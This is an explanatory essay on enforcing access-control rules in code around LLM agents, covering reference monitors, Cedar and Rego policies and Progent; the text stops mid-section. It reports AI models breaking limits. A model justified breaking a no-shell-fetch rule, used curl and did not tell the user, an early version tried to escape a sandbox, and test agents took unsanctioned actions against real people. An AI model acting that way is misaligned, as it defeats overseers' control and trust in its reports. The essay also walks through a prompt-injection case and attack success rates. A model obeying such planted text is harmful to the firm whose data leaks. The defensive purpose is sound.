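# Deterministic enforcement of access control, contracts and audit trails in systems containing language models

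## Deterministic enforcement and the systems it protects

Deterministic enforcement means that fixed program code allows or blocks an action, and always makes the same decision given the same policy, action and recorded facts. Systems containing language models need it because a language model produces text by sampling from learned probabilities, so its output can vary from run to run and can be influenced by anything in its input. This mattered less when models only wrote text for people to read. Firms now build agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a model and carry out the actions it proposes, such as opening files, changing database records and sending email.

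Instructing a model to "never email documents outside the firm" makes a forbidden email less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model won't send one. Code between the model and the mail server can block the email every time, whatever the model wrote. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant pattern of defence. Such a policy is a set of machine-readable rules about which actions to allow.

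### A document agent and its loop

For example, a firm's purchasing staff might use a document agent with two tools, `read_file` and `send_email`, which are functions that the program around the model can run. The firm wants the agent to email summaries to staff and to read one folder, which holds the files a vendor has sent and the firm's notes on the purchase, including the highest price it would pay. Dana, a buyer, asks for a summary of the vendor's offer by email.

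Anthropic's *How tool use works* documents the cycle that follows for the company's Claude models. On Dana's request it runs like this:

1. The program sends the model Dana's request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool and its arguments.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names `read_file` and gives the path of the vendor's offer.
3. The program extracts the name and the path, reads the file, and adds the contents to the conversation as a tool result.
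4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with a call to `send_email`. The arguments are Dana's address and the text of the summary.
5. The program sends the email, adds the mail server's confirmation to the conversation and calls the model once more. The model answers in plain text, and the loop ends.

Until the program acts in step 5, there is only text describing an email. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) likewise leaves it to the application to execute a requested call or not. The natural place for a check is therefore between parsing a tool call and running the function.

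Some tools, including web search and code execution, are an exception because they run on Anthropic's servers. The firm's program usually receives the reply only after the operation has finished, so a check inside the firm's loop comes too late to prevent it.

### How the wrong email gets sent

Suppose the vendor's file contains a sentence telling whoever processes it to email the purchasing notes to an outside address. A model may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as an instruction. The loop makes this possible. The program keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results as separate messages, each with a role, but Costa and colleagues point out that it then serialises the whole conversation into one string for the model. The vendor's sentence therefore reaches the model through the same channel as Dana's request.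 The attacker doesn't need an account at the firm, just a document that somebody will ask the agent to read. The resulting `send_email` call looks ordinary because it has the right format, uses a tool the agent is supposed to have, and runs under credentials the firm issued.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their agent, running the small model GPT-4.1-mini, had an email tool and a file system containing classified documents, and was asked to summarise a document and email the summary. In the attack version, the document contained instructions to send top-secret data to an outsider. With only a written instruction against leaking data, the agent leaked merger plans in all five trials. With a checker outside the model, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three policy settings, and still completed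 the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of one scenario on a small model are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general, but they do show that a checker can stop the email without relying on the model to resist the injection.

Agents also take wrong actions when there is no attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread what users want or make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can be similar to those of an attack. For example, Dana's agent might pick the wrong Dana from the staff directory.

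Code that blocks such slips can also help the agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with long written rules on matters such as refunds and cancellations. All the agents had the rules in their prompts. Adding a checker that blocked violations and returned the reason to the model raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail ones, though the retail difference is small enough to be chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar gain from a few small Python conditions on tool arguments and database contents. According to the paper, an agent that silently writes a wrong record often can't recover afterwards, so blocking the write saves the task.

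### What the check computes

Written as a function, the check is

decide(policy, action, identity, state) → allow or deny

For Dana's email, the action is `send_email` with its recipient and text. The identity is the agent acting for Dana, which the program establishes from login credentials, not from anything the model wrote. The state is the information in the program's records that the rules refer to, such as which files the agent has opened in this session. Palumbo and colleagues' system collects these inputs each time the agent attempts an action and evaluates the rules in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. They chose Datalog partly because, in the version they use, evaluation on a finite set of facts always terminates and gives exactly one result.

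Because the model is random, two runs of Dana's request may produce different tool calls, but this function always gives the same verdict for the same call and the same recorded facts. A rule that allows email only in office hours is still deterministic if the time is one of the inputs. A rule that consults a second model is only as repeatable as that model. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately allow such rules by letting policy writers call a classifier from inside a rule.

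"Deterministic" means only that a checker's decisions are repeatable, so a checker that allows everything is deterministic. Three other properties matter at least as much as repeatability, and a system can have any of the four without the others.

Enforcement in code depends on the policy being right. Suppose the firm's rule lets the agent email anyone in the staff directory, and the directory includes a contractor who also works for the vendor. The code will let the price notes go to that contractor every time. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, states that the monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. Enforcement also depends on the facts being right. If an attacker has taken over the directory, it can return a false address for Dana, and the check will apply a correct rule to that address. Palumbo and colleagues list true inputs as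 a condition of their guarantee, separate from the assumption that the policy matches what the user meant.

A check cannot stop an action that never reaches it. If the firm later adds a tool that runs shell commands, a script could open its own connection to a mail server without calling `send_email`. *Kairos* (2026) criticizes checkers placed where the program dispatches tool calls because they cover only the actions an agent declares.

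The checker can also crash, or time out while looking up Dana's address. Being deterministic doesn't guarantee that it will block the email when this happens, so someone has to choose that behavior and test it.

### Older ideas the field relies on

In 1972 the US Air Force had a version of this problem with people. It wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that somebody with a legitimate account would write programs to get at other people's data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea on which most later work rests. A reference monitor enforces the authorised relationships between subjects (users and programs) and objects (files, devices, other programs). It checks every reference a program makes against a list of what that user may do. The study attached three requirements to the mechanism that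 does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson illustrated these requirements with a real machine that did not meet them. The Honeywell HIS 635 had a hardware register that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that register's checking suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Even if the operating system is counted as the checker, it was far too big to analyse, at 200,000 to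 300,000 instructions, and a number of penetration exercises had defeated it.

An agent under prompt injection closely resembles the Air Force's malicious user, because it has a legitimate account and hostile instructions. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and assume nothing about how the model reasons. In their system, the trusted computing base (the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold) consists of the code that intercepts actions, the code that records events and what influenced them, and the monitor. The model is not part of this base, which is the approach's main attraction, because nobody knows how to verify a model in the way needed to meet the third requirement. Small checking code can be verified, as in *Agenra*, where the core that checks each call is a compiled program in Lean, a language in which a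 computer checks proofs, and its functions come with proofs.

The agent must not be able to change the trusted part. If Dana's agent could write to the folder where the firm stores its policy file, one injected instruction could make it rewrite the rules. The concept also doesn't cover everything the monitor depends on. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that its communications are protected and that its hardware works.

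*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of them come up often in work on agents.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions the job needs. It limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs somebody must examine after a misuse. If the account behind Dana's agent cannot open the payroll folder, the folder is protected from the agent even if a rule about payroll is wrong. Under strict least privilege, the agent could use only the one file and one recipient that Dana's request needs. The firm has allowed a whole folder and all staff as recipients, presumably because nobody wants to write new permissions for every request, and this exposes the price notes.

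Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and it made them wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the document agent checks Dana's permissions at nine and reuses the result all day, it will miss that Dana changed departments at noon. If the agent crashes and resends its queued emails on restart, their authorization must be checked too.

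Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this is that people are more likely to notice when a system wrongly refuses an action than when it wrongly allows one. Suppose the firm lists the addresses the agent may write to and misspells Dana's. Dana gets no summary and complains, and somebody fixes the list. If the firm instead lists the addresses the agent may not write to and forgets one, the email goes out and everything appears to work. Palumbo and colleagues support both styles of rule. In their system, a denial overrides a permission, and whoever deploys the system chooses the default for cases where no rule applies. For an agent that sends email, that default should be to refuse.

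Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and thought a design that violates one deserves careful review.

### Deciding and enforcing

Current standards split the check into two components. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns a decision. The policy enforcement point controls access to the resource, requests the decision and carries it out. In the document agent, the enforcement point is the few lines of code that run just before `send_email`, while the decision point may be a library in the same program or a server elsewhere in the firm. The split lets the mail system, the file store and the agent share one set of rules. It also means that a correct decision point has no effect if the enforcement code doesn't request its decision or doesn't act on it.

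*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the requests and responses between enforcement points and decision points. A request names a subject (Dana), an action (send), a resource (the message) and a context such as the time, and the response is true or false. Many decision points keep no state, so the enforcement point has to send every attribute the rules need. If it sends a wrong one, the decision will be wrong too.

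The standards also confirm that blocking on failure needs a separate decision. In the API of Gazitt and colleagues, an error in evaluating one request in a batch defaults to false, but an error affecting the whole exchange comes back as an HTTP error code, which the firm's code must treat as a refusal. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for writing policies, has four possible verdicts: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate, the last of which covers errors during evaluation. The draft does not define what its basic enforcement point should do when the verdict is "not applicable" or "indeterminate". Two firms could therefore both comply with the draft, and during the same outage one could send Dana's email while the other held it.

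### Actions, replies and records

The most familiar use of such code is to control which actions may happen, but it can also check a model's replies and the records a system keeps. Before the program emails Dana's summary, it can require that the model's reply contain a vendor name, a delivery date and a total price, and that the price appear somewhere in the vendor's file. A contract consists of conditions like these and conditions that must hold before the program calls the model. *Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a layer of ordinary code compares each reply with a fixed schema, blocks a reply that fails, and decides whether to ask the model again, up to a set limit such as three attempts. Code can confirm that the price occurs in the file, but it cannot determine whether the summary is fair to the vendor.

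When the attempts run out, O'Neill's design halts the agent and writes the details of the error to a ledger for people to review. A rule can also require record-keeping, for example that the program store the proposed call, the verdict and the identity behind it before any email leaves. An audit trail consists of such records and lets a later reader establish what the system did and under whose authority. The verdict alone is not enough, because a log showing that the firm's code allowed Dana's email does not show that the email arrived. *Agenra* points out that a tool can fail after the monitor has authorised the call, and its monitor counts the attempt against the agent's quota even if the outcome is unknown.

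## Why not let the model enforce the rules?

A firm could leave the whole job to a model. It could write the email rule into the agent's instructions, or ask a second model to approve each tool call. Models can read rules in plain English and usually follow them. The argument for using code instead has four premises:

1. A model's reply depends on all the text it receives, including text an attacker wrote.
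2. No known training or prompting makes a model resist every such text.
3. Some rules must hold on every action, not just on average.
4. Ordinary code can decide those rules without trusting the model's reasoning.

If all four are true, code should decide the rules that must always hold and that it is able to decide. The conclusion doesn't cover the other rules a firm cares about.

### Text the attacker wrote

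The vendor's file and Dana's request reach the model in the same string, and the model's reply depends on all its input, so the vendor's text can influence the reply. A second model acting as a guard has the same weakness if it reads that text, or an email the first model wrote after reading it. The firm could show the guard only the tool's name and the recipient's address. An attacker would then have very little room to influence the guard, but a few lines of code could do the same check.

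A model's output can depend on a text without the model following the instructions in it, though. A model can read the vendor's planted sentence and still carry on with the summary, so the argument needs evidence about how often models follow such instructions.

### How well current models resist

Leading models now ignore most injected instructions. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models, and it has turned the results into a benchmark with several developers and government institutes in Britain and the US. In September 2026 Anthropic reported scores on 1,804 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on many models, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the document of test results published with the model). The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once, and includes some scores from the July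 system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Edition of the test | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |

In the September edition, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others scored between 24% and 53%.

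Opus 5 resisted attacks less well in September than in July, probably because the later edition of the test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. A resistance figure applies only to the model and attacks tested, and somebody can always write new attacks.

Tests with fixed attacks also overstate a model's resistance, because a real attacker can change the wording after a failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to published detectors and other defences generally get past them, and Anthropic cites it as a warning against fixed test sets. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves its injections by trial and error. The firm trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Against Fable 5.1, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31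 of the 40 scenarios.

That figure is weaker evidence against Fable 5.1 than it looks, because a filter meant to stop people using the model for hacking diverted 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. But customers get the older model's answers too. Anthropic adds that real attackers rarely know the target system this well or get so many tries without somebody noticing.

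New models don't improve in every respect either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports injection results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every test, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), resistance got worse for text that staff paste in themselves. Dana would be exposed to this weakness when copying the vendor's offer into the chat instead of asking the agent to open the file.

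Laboratories are hard to rank by the cards they publish for their own models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 attacks and 63 defences from the research literature and concluded that strong safety training does not guarantee that a model will withstand a determined attacker. Their own experiments used two small models, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models.

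### What the NIST proof proves

These results show that nobody has built a fully resistant model, but they leave open whether one is possible. NIST, the US standards agency, seemed to settle that question in June 2026, when it announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that screen an AI system's inputs and outputs) is robust against all adversarial prompts.

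The proof itself is narrower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapted a 1974 theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns the prompts that a policy blocks, and statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". The argument runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
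2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some blocked prompt. Then somebody could write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
3. This program contains a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
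4. So a program shorter than *n* bits outputs the prompt, and the statement is false. A checker that accepts only true statements could not have verified it.

The proof shows that every such checker will fail to verify some true statements about the length of programs that output blocked prompts. This doesn't mean that any prompt gets through, because the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof, and the statement the checker can't verify is about program length, not whether to block them.

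Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. A filter that refuses every prompt is a trivial counterexample. A more useful one is an agent with no email tool and no other route to a mail server, which won't send an email whatever the prompt says. Vassilev also counts policy engines and approval workflows as guardrails, so if the conclusion did follow, it would count against enforcement in code as well. NIST's practical advice, which is sensible regardless of the theorem, is to keep searching for new attacks, update the defences and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

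The claim that no known method makes a model resist every malicious text therefore rests on experience, which is fairly consistent. But attacks on the leading laboratories' models are succeeding less often, and a future model might make the claim false.

### Rules that must hold every time

Suppose a model breaks the email rule with probability *p* on each action, independently of the other actions. The chance of at least one violation in *n* actions is

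1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1 in 10,000 and *n* = 100,000, the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about 0.000045. The chance of at least one violation is then 99.995%, and the firm should expect about ten violations. If 200 employees each have an agent that takes ten actions a day, the agents reach 100,000 actions in 50 working days. The chance of at least one violation passes 50% on the fourth day.

A rate of this order is plausible even without an attacker. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, including early versions, it found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's replies. In one case, the model had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with shell commands. In its written reasoning, it mentioned the rule and then justified breaking it. It fetched the page with `curl`, a standard download command, and didn't tell the user.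 In another case, an early version tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but failed because the sandbox didn't have the weakness it tried to exploit.

Many rules don't need to hold every time. Ten clumsy summaries in 100,000 do little harm, but ten emails telling vendors the highest price the firm would pay are more serious because nobody can take them back. Firms already tolerate employees misdirecting emails, which is a fair reason to accept a small error rate where mistakes are minor or reversible. It's a weaker reason where one agent serves the whole firm and repeats the same mistake far faster than an employee could. Code fails too, but somebody can usually find the faulty line or missing rule and fix it.

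The formula also assumes that *p* is fixed, but an attacker can raise it. A measured *p* is an average over the inputs the model received, whereas attackers try different wordings, perhaps on their own account with the same model, and send the one that works. If the vendor finds a sentence that succeeds nine times in ten, then *p* for that vendor's files is 0.9, however well the model did on ordinary documents. Anthropic notes that an attacker can also send one such email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

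The formula predicts accidents reasonably well but attacks poorly, because repeated attacks are not independent of each other. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula, which assumes independence, would give practically 100%. Presumably attacks kept failing in some scenarios however often they were repeated, and succeeded quickly in others.

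### A model at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely piece. If the servers also do their arithmetic identically every time, the model gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same input. Deterministic enforcement requires this repeatability, which raises the question of whether the firm could use the model as the checker.

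Nobody can state or verify what a language model will do with a new input. Costa and colleagues write that models behave "stochastically and in weakly specified ways", and setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness. If the model refuses to send an email to an outside address, the firm still can't be sure that it will refuse the same email with one extra sentence. Testing can't provide that assurance because, as Vassilev points out, there aren't enough resources on Earth to try every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and models now accept inputs as long as a shelf of books.

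A programmer can read `recipient in staff_directory` and work out what it does for every possible address without testing each one. Nobody can yet read the billions of learned numbers that make up a large model and work out what it will do for every input.

Repeatability can help an attacker. At temperature zero, an injection that worked in testing will work every time the rest of the input is the same, whereas it may fail in a real attack if the model samples its output randomly.

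### What code can decide

The last premise holds for rules about facts in the program's records. Code can check whether the recipient is in the staff directory, whether a file is in the permitted folder, or whether Dana's agent has already sent 20 emails today. These checks don't depend on the model's reason for sending the email.

Deterministic enforcement fails for rules about meaning. "Don't reveal our negotiating position" is a good rule, but no simple comparison can determine whether a text breaks it. A summary might leave out the firm's top price but say that the vendor's offer is "comfortably within range". Searching the text for the number would miss the leak. An employee would spot it at once, and a good model probably would too.

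Sometimes the firm can replace such a rule with a stricter one that code can check. For example, once the agent has opened the purchasing folder, the firm could forbid it to email anyone outside. That stops the agent from emailing the price notes directly to outsiders, but it also stops Dana from having the agent read the offer and ask the vendor about a delivery date. If this happens often, staff may start pasting documents into another chatbot that has no checks.

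How much work the rules block depends partly on the agent's design. Costa and colleagues compared two agents under deterministic enforcement, a basic one and one designed to keep untrusted text out of the model's view where possible. The second completed 8% more benchmark tasks than the first with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, though both models are now old. Better design lets an agent do more under fixed rules, but it doesn't enable those rules to decide questions that depend on meaning.

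### Where a model-based filter belongs

When no exact rule exists, a filter that is right most of the time is better than nothing. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the coding tests on Fable 5.1, the probes cut Shade's success rate from 9.26% to 2.05%. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines such probes with a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5 in July, auto mode reduced successful attacks from 3.70% of attempts to none.

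The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an optimistic reading of the absence of successful attacks. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, or 1,290 in total. Even if these attempts were independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 1 in 430, at the 95% confidence level. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an AI-written digest of a post by the programmer Simon Willison, describes an injection that usually got past auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool. This is second-hand evidence about a different setting, but it is the kind of result one would expect when new people start attacking a system.

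Filters also have drawbacks. Mia and colleagues found that defences against attacks on models vary widely with the model and the attack, and can cause needless refusals, worse answers and delays. They also found that a run can include unsafe steps even when its final response looks safe. A filter that checks only the agent's closing message to Dana would approve "Done, I've sent the summary" even if the price notes had already gone out.

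Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (March 2026), a design decision record, keeps language models out of the allow-or-deny decision in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions before they run. The toolkit evaluates rules that people write as structured text or in policy languages such as Rego and Cedar. Microsoft wants verdicts to be testable, auditable and safe when something fails, so they must not depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". It also cites speed, since its rules take less than a millisecond to evaluate, whereas guards built on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

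Speed is the weakest reason not to let a model enforce the rules, since an agent usually spends longer waiting for its own model than for a guard model's check. Availability is a better reason, because if a remote guard model goes down, the firm must either stop every agent or let them act unchecked.

Microsoft accepts that this leaves no room for judgement about open text in the final decision. People exercise that judgement instead when they draft policies or review "shadow-mode" findings, which typically come from running a rule without letting it block anything. A model could help with both tasks, but someone would still have to check that any policy it drafted meant what the firm intended.

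This division of work would not catch "comfortably within range" in Dana's email. A firm that wants to catch such phrases while the agent is running can add a filter without giving up the guarantee, provided the filter can only refuse:

allow(action) = rules(action) AND filter(action)

If the vendor's text fools the filter, the fixed rules still apply. If the filter is too strict, it blocks an email that Dana should have been able to send. The firm loses the guarantee only if it lets the filter allow something the rules have refused. It will be tempted to do this the first time a rule blocks something harmless.

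## Permission for a single action

A model's tool call contains only a tool name and some arguments, while a firm's rules usually refer to people, teams and files. The program around the model has to connect the two. When Dana's agent proposes an email, the program works through five steps:

1. It intercepts the call, holding the request instead of running `send_email`.
2. It parses the arguments into typed values, such as a list of addresses and a body, and refuses a call it can't parse.
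3. It adds Dana's identity from the login session and the owner of each address from the staff directory.
4. It evaluates the policy on all of this.
5. It runs the function with the values it checked, or blocks the call and returns a reason to the model.

The parsing is easy to get wrong. If the checker reads only the first address in the "to" field but the mail library delivers to all of them, an email addressed to Dana and then an outsider will pass. The program should check every recipient, including blind copies, and build the email from the parsed values it checked.

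### Roles and attributes

Under role-based access control, a firm assigns permissions to roles such as "buyer", and each person gets the permissions of the roles they hold. Under attribute-based access control, a rule compares properties of the person, the resource and the circumstances, for example whether a file belongs to the reader's department. Roles are easier to review because an administrator can list who holds each one, but every new distinction needs a new role. Attributes allow finer rules, but those rules depend on accurate records. Most policy languages, including the two below, support both.

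### An email policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon. A request to its engine has four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other facts. Each policy either permits or forbids. Its scope names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and it may add conditions. Two policies are enough for the firm's email tool if the resource is the recipient's mailbox:

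```
// P1
permit (
    principal in Team::"purchasing",
    action == Action::"send_email",
    resource in Directory::"staff"
);

// P2
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"send_email",
    resource
)
when { resource.contractor };
```

P1 lets the purchasing team email anyone in the staff directory. P2 covers the contractor who is in that directory but also works for the vendor.

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine evaluates every policy and then combines the results. If the request satisfies any forbid policy, the engine denies it. If the request satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, the engine allows it. Otherwise, the engine denies it.

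The first call to evaluate emails Dana's own summary. The principal is `User::"dana"` and the resource is `Mailbox::"dana@firm.example"`. The request satisfies P1 because Dana belongs to the purchasing team, the action matches and the mailbox is in the staff directory. P2 covers every email, but its condition is false because Dana isn't a contractor. The engine allows the email because one policy permits it and none forbids it.

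In the second call, the agent tries to email Lee, the contractor. The request satisfies P1 again, since Lee is in the directory. It also satisfies P2, and a forbid overrides a permit, so the engine denies the email. The order of the policies makes no difference, and adding another permit later would not allow the email.

An email to the vendor's outside address fails for a different reason. That address isn't in the directory, so P1 doesn't apply, and no other policy permits the email. This is default deny, Cedar's version of the fail-safe default.

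Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, which can be unsafe. The firm has no record for the outside mailbox, so the engine can't look up `resource.contractor`, and P2 produces an error. Skipping P2 does no harm here, because nothing permits the email anyway. But if somebody adds a new contractor to the staff directory and leaves the contractor field empty, the engine also skips P2, and P1 lets the email through.

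Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error. They decided against it because an application that worked with 100 policies might refuse everything once somebody added a faulty 101st. The engine does report errors along with its decision, so the firm's code can refuse the email whenever a forbid policy fails. The firm can also replace P2's `when` clause with one that counts a missing value against the email:

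```
unless { resource has contractor && !resource.contractor };
```

### The same rules in Rego

Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, is more general. A Rego policy computes values from structured data, and its author decides what those values mean. The firm's two rules could look like this:

```
package email

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "send_email"
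    "purchasing" in input.user.teams
    input.recipient in data.staff
    not blocked
}

blocked if input.recipient in data.contractors
```

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that every line in a rule's body must hold, while several rules with the same name are alternatives. Policy authors must therefore write default deny and the priority of forbids themselves, whereas Cedar builds them in. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends the `default` line for access control because without it a refused request produces no value, which the enforcement code must then treat as a denial.

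The line `not blocked` is easier to forget. If a colleague adds a second `allow` rule for the sales team without it, sales staff can email Lee. The email also goes out if the list of contractors fails to load, because `blocked` then has no value and `not blocked` succeeds. Rego's flexibility helps with complicated data, but for a plain yes-or-no permission, Cedar leaves fewer ways to make a dangerous mistake.

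A firm could also skip the engine and let a model read the policy and decide. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, using 1,215 requests from public examples of Cedar and OpenFGA, another permission system. They counted the engines' decisions as the correct answers. The open model Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% right, wrongly approving one request and wrongly refusing ten. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B got 69.4% right and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

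The best of these scores is good, and larger models may do better, but the engine is always right by definition because its answer is what the policy means. Jing and colleagues also tested an extra reviewer by putting OpenAI's guard model GPT-OSS Safeguard behind Qwen3.5-27B and requiring both to agree. The pair avoided the one wrong approval but refused an additional 171 legitimate requests.

### Amazon's service for agents

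Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that applies Cedar to agents' tool calls. It became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that intercepts each request, evaluates it against policies stored outside the agent's code, and logs the decision. Customers can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in English. If they use English, the service drafts the Cedar code, validates it against the tools' definitions, and checks for rules that are too broad, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

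AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The policy checks the username in the user's login token and requires `context.input.amount < 500`. It therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, even though the stated requirement allows it.

The service restricts what a Cedar policy can refer to. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy can use the caller's identity, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments, but authors can't define their own types of entity. The firm could not write `resource in Directory::"staff"`. It would have to test the text of the address instead, perhaps with

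```
context.input.to like "*@firm.example"
```

This pattern accepts Lee's address if the contractor has one at the firm, so the firm would have to forbid Lee by name. If the email tool accepts several addresses in one string, the pattern also accepts an outsider's address followed by Dana's.

AWS now supports a second policy language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on more than the current request. A Dogwood rule can refer to earlier calls in the session or to a score from a content filter.

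### Permissions wider than the task

P1 gives the agent more permission than Dana's request needs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents using such surplus permission. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with several models, giving the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents used the internet to take a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

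*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this as a failure of authority, since the agents could do more than anyone intended. AISI warns against generalising and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

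The permission was too broad, whatever the agents' reasons. "Internet access" covered both downloading a tool and contacting a stranger, so no rule could allow one and block the other. AISI is now building finer network controls. A list of approved sites might not be enough, because GitHub, where the most serious case took place, both supplies software and accepts public contributions. A useful rule would have to distinguish downloading from posting.

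### Progent and policies for each task

To give each task a narrow policy without extra work for the user, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write the policy and ordinary code enforce it. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. In simplified notation, the policy for Dana's request might be:

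```
allow read_file  when path == "purchasing/offer.pdf"
allow send_email when to == "dana@firm.example"
```

For each call, Progent's checker selects the rules for that tool and tries the forbid rules first, then the allow rules. If none applies, it blocks the call. The fallback for a blocked call can be to stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. The experiments used the error message, which contains the reason for the block and an instruction to continue with the original task by other means. Dana can therefore still get the summary after the checker has blocked an injected email.

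Some tasks reveal what they need only along the way. If Dana asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the email. Progent therefore lets a model revise the policy after each tool call:

1. The model first decides whether the call could make an update necessary. It doesn't see the call's result at this stage, because an attacker may have written it.
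2. If an update may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, compares the new policy with the old one.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

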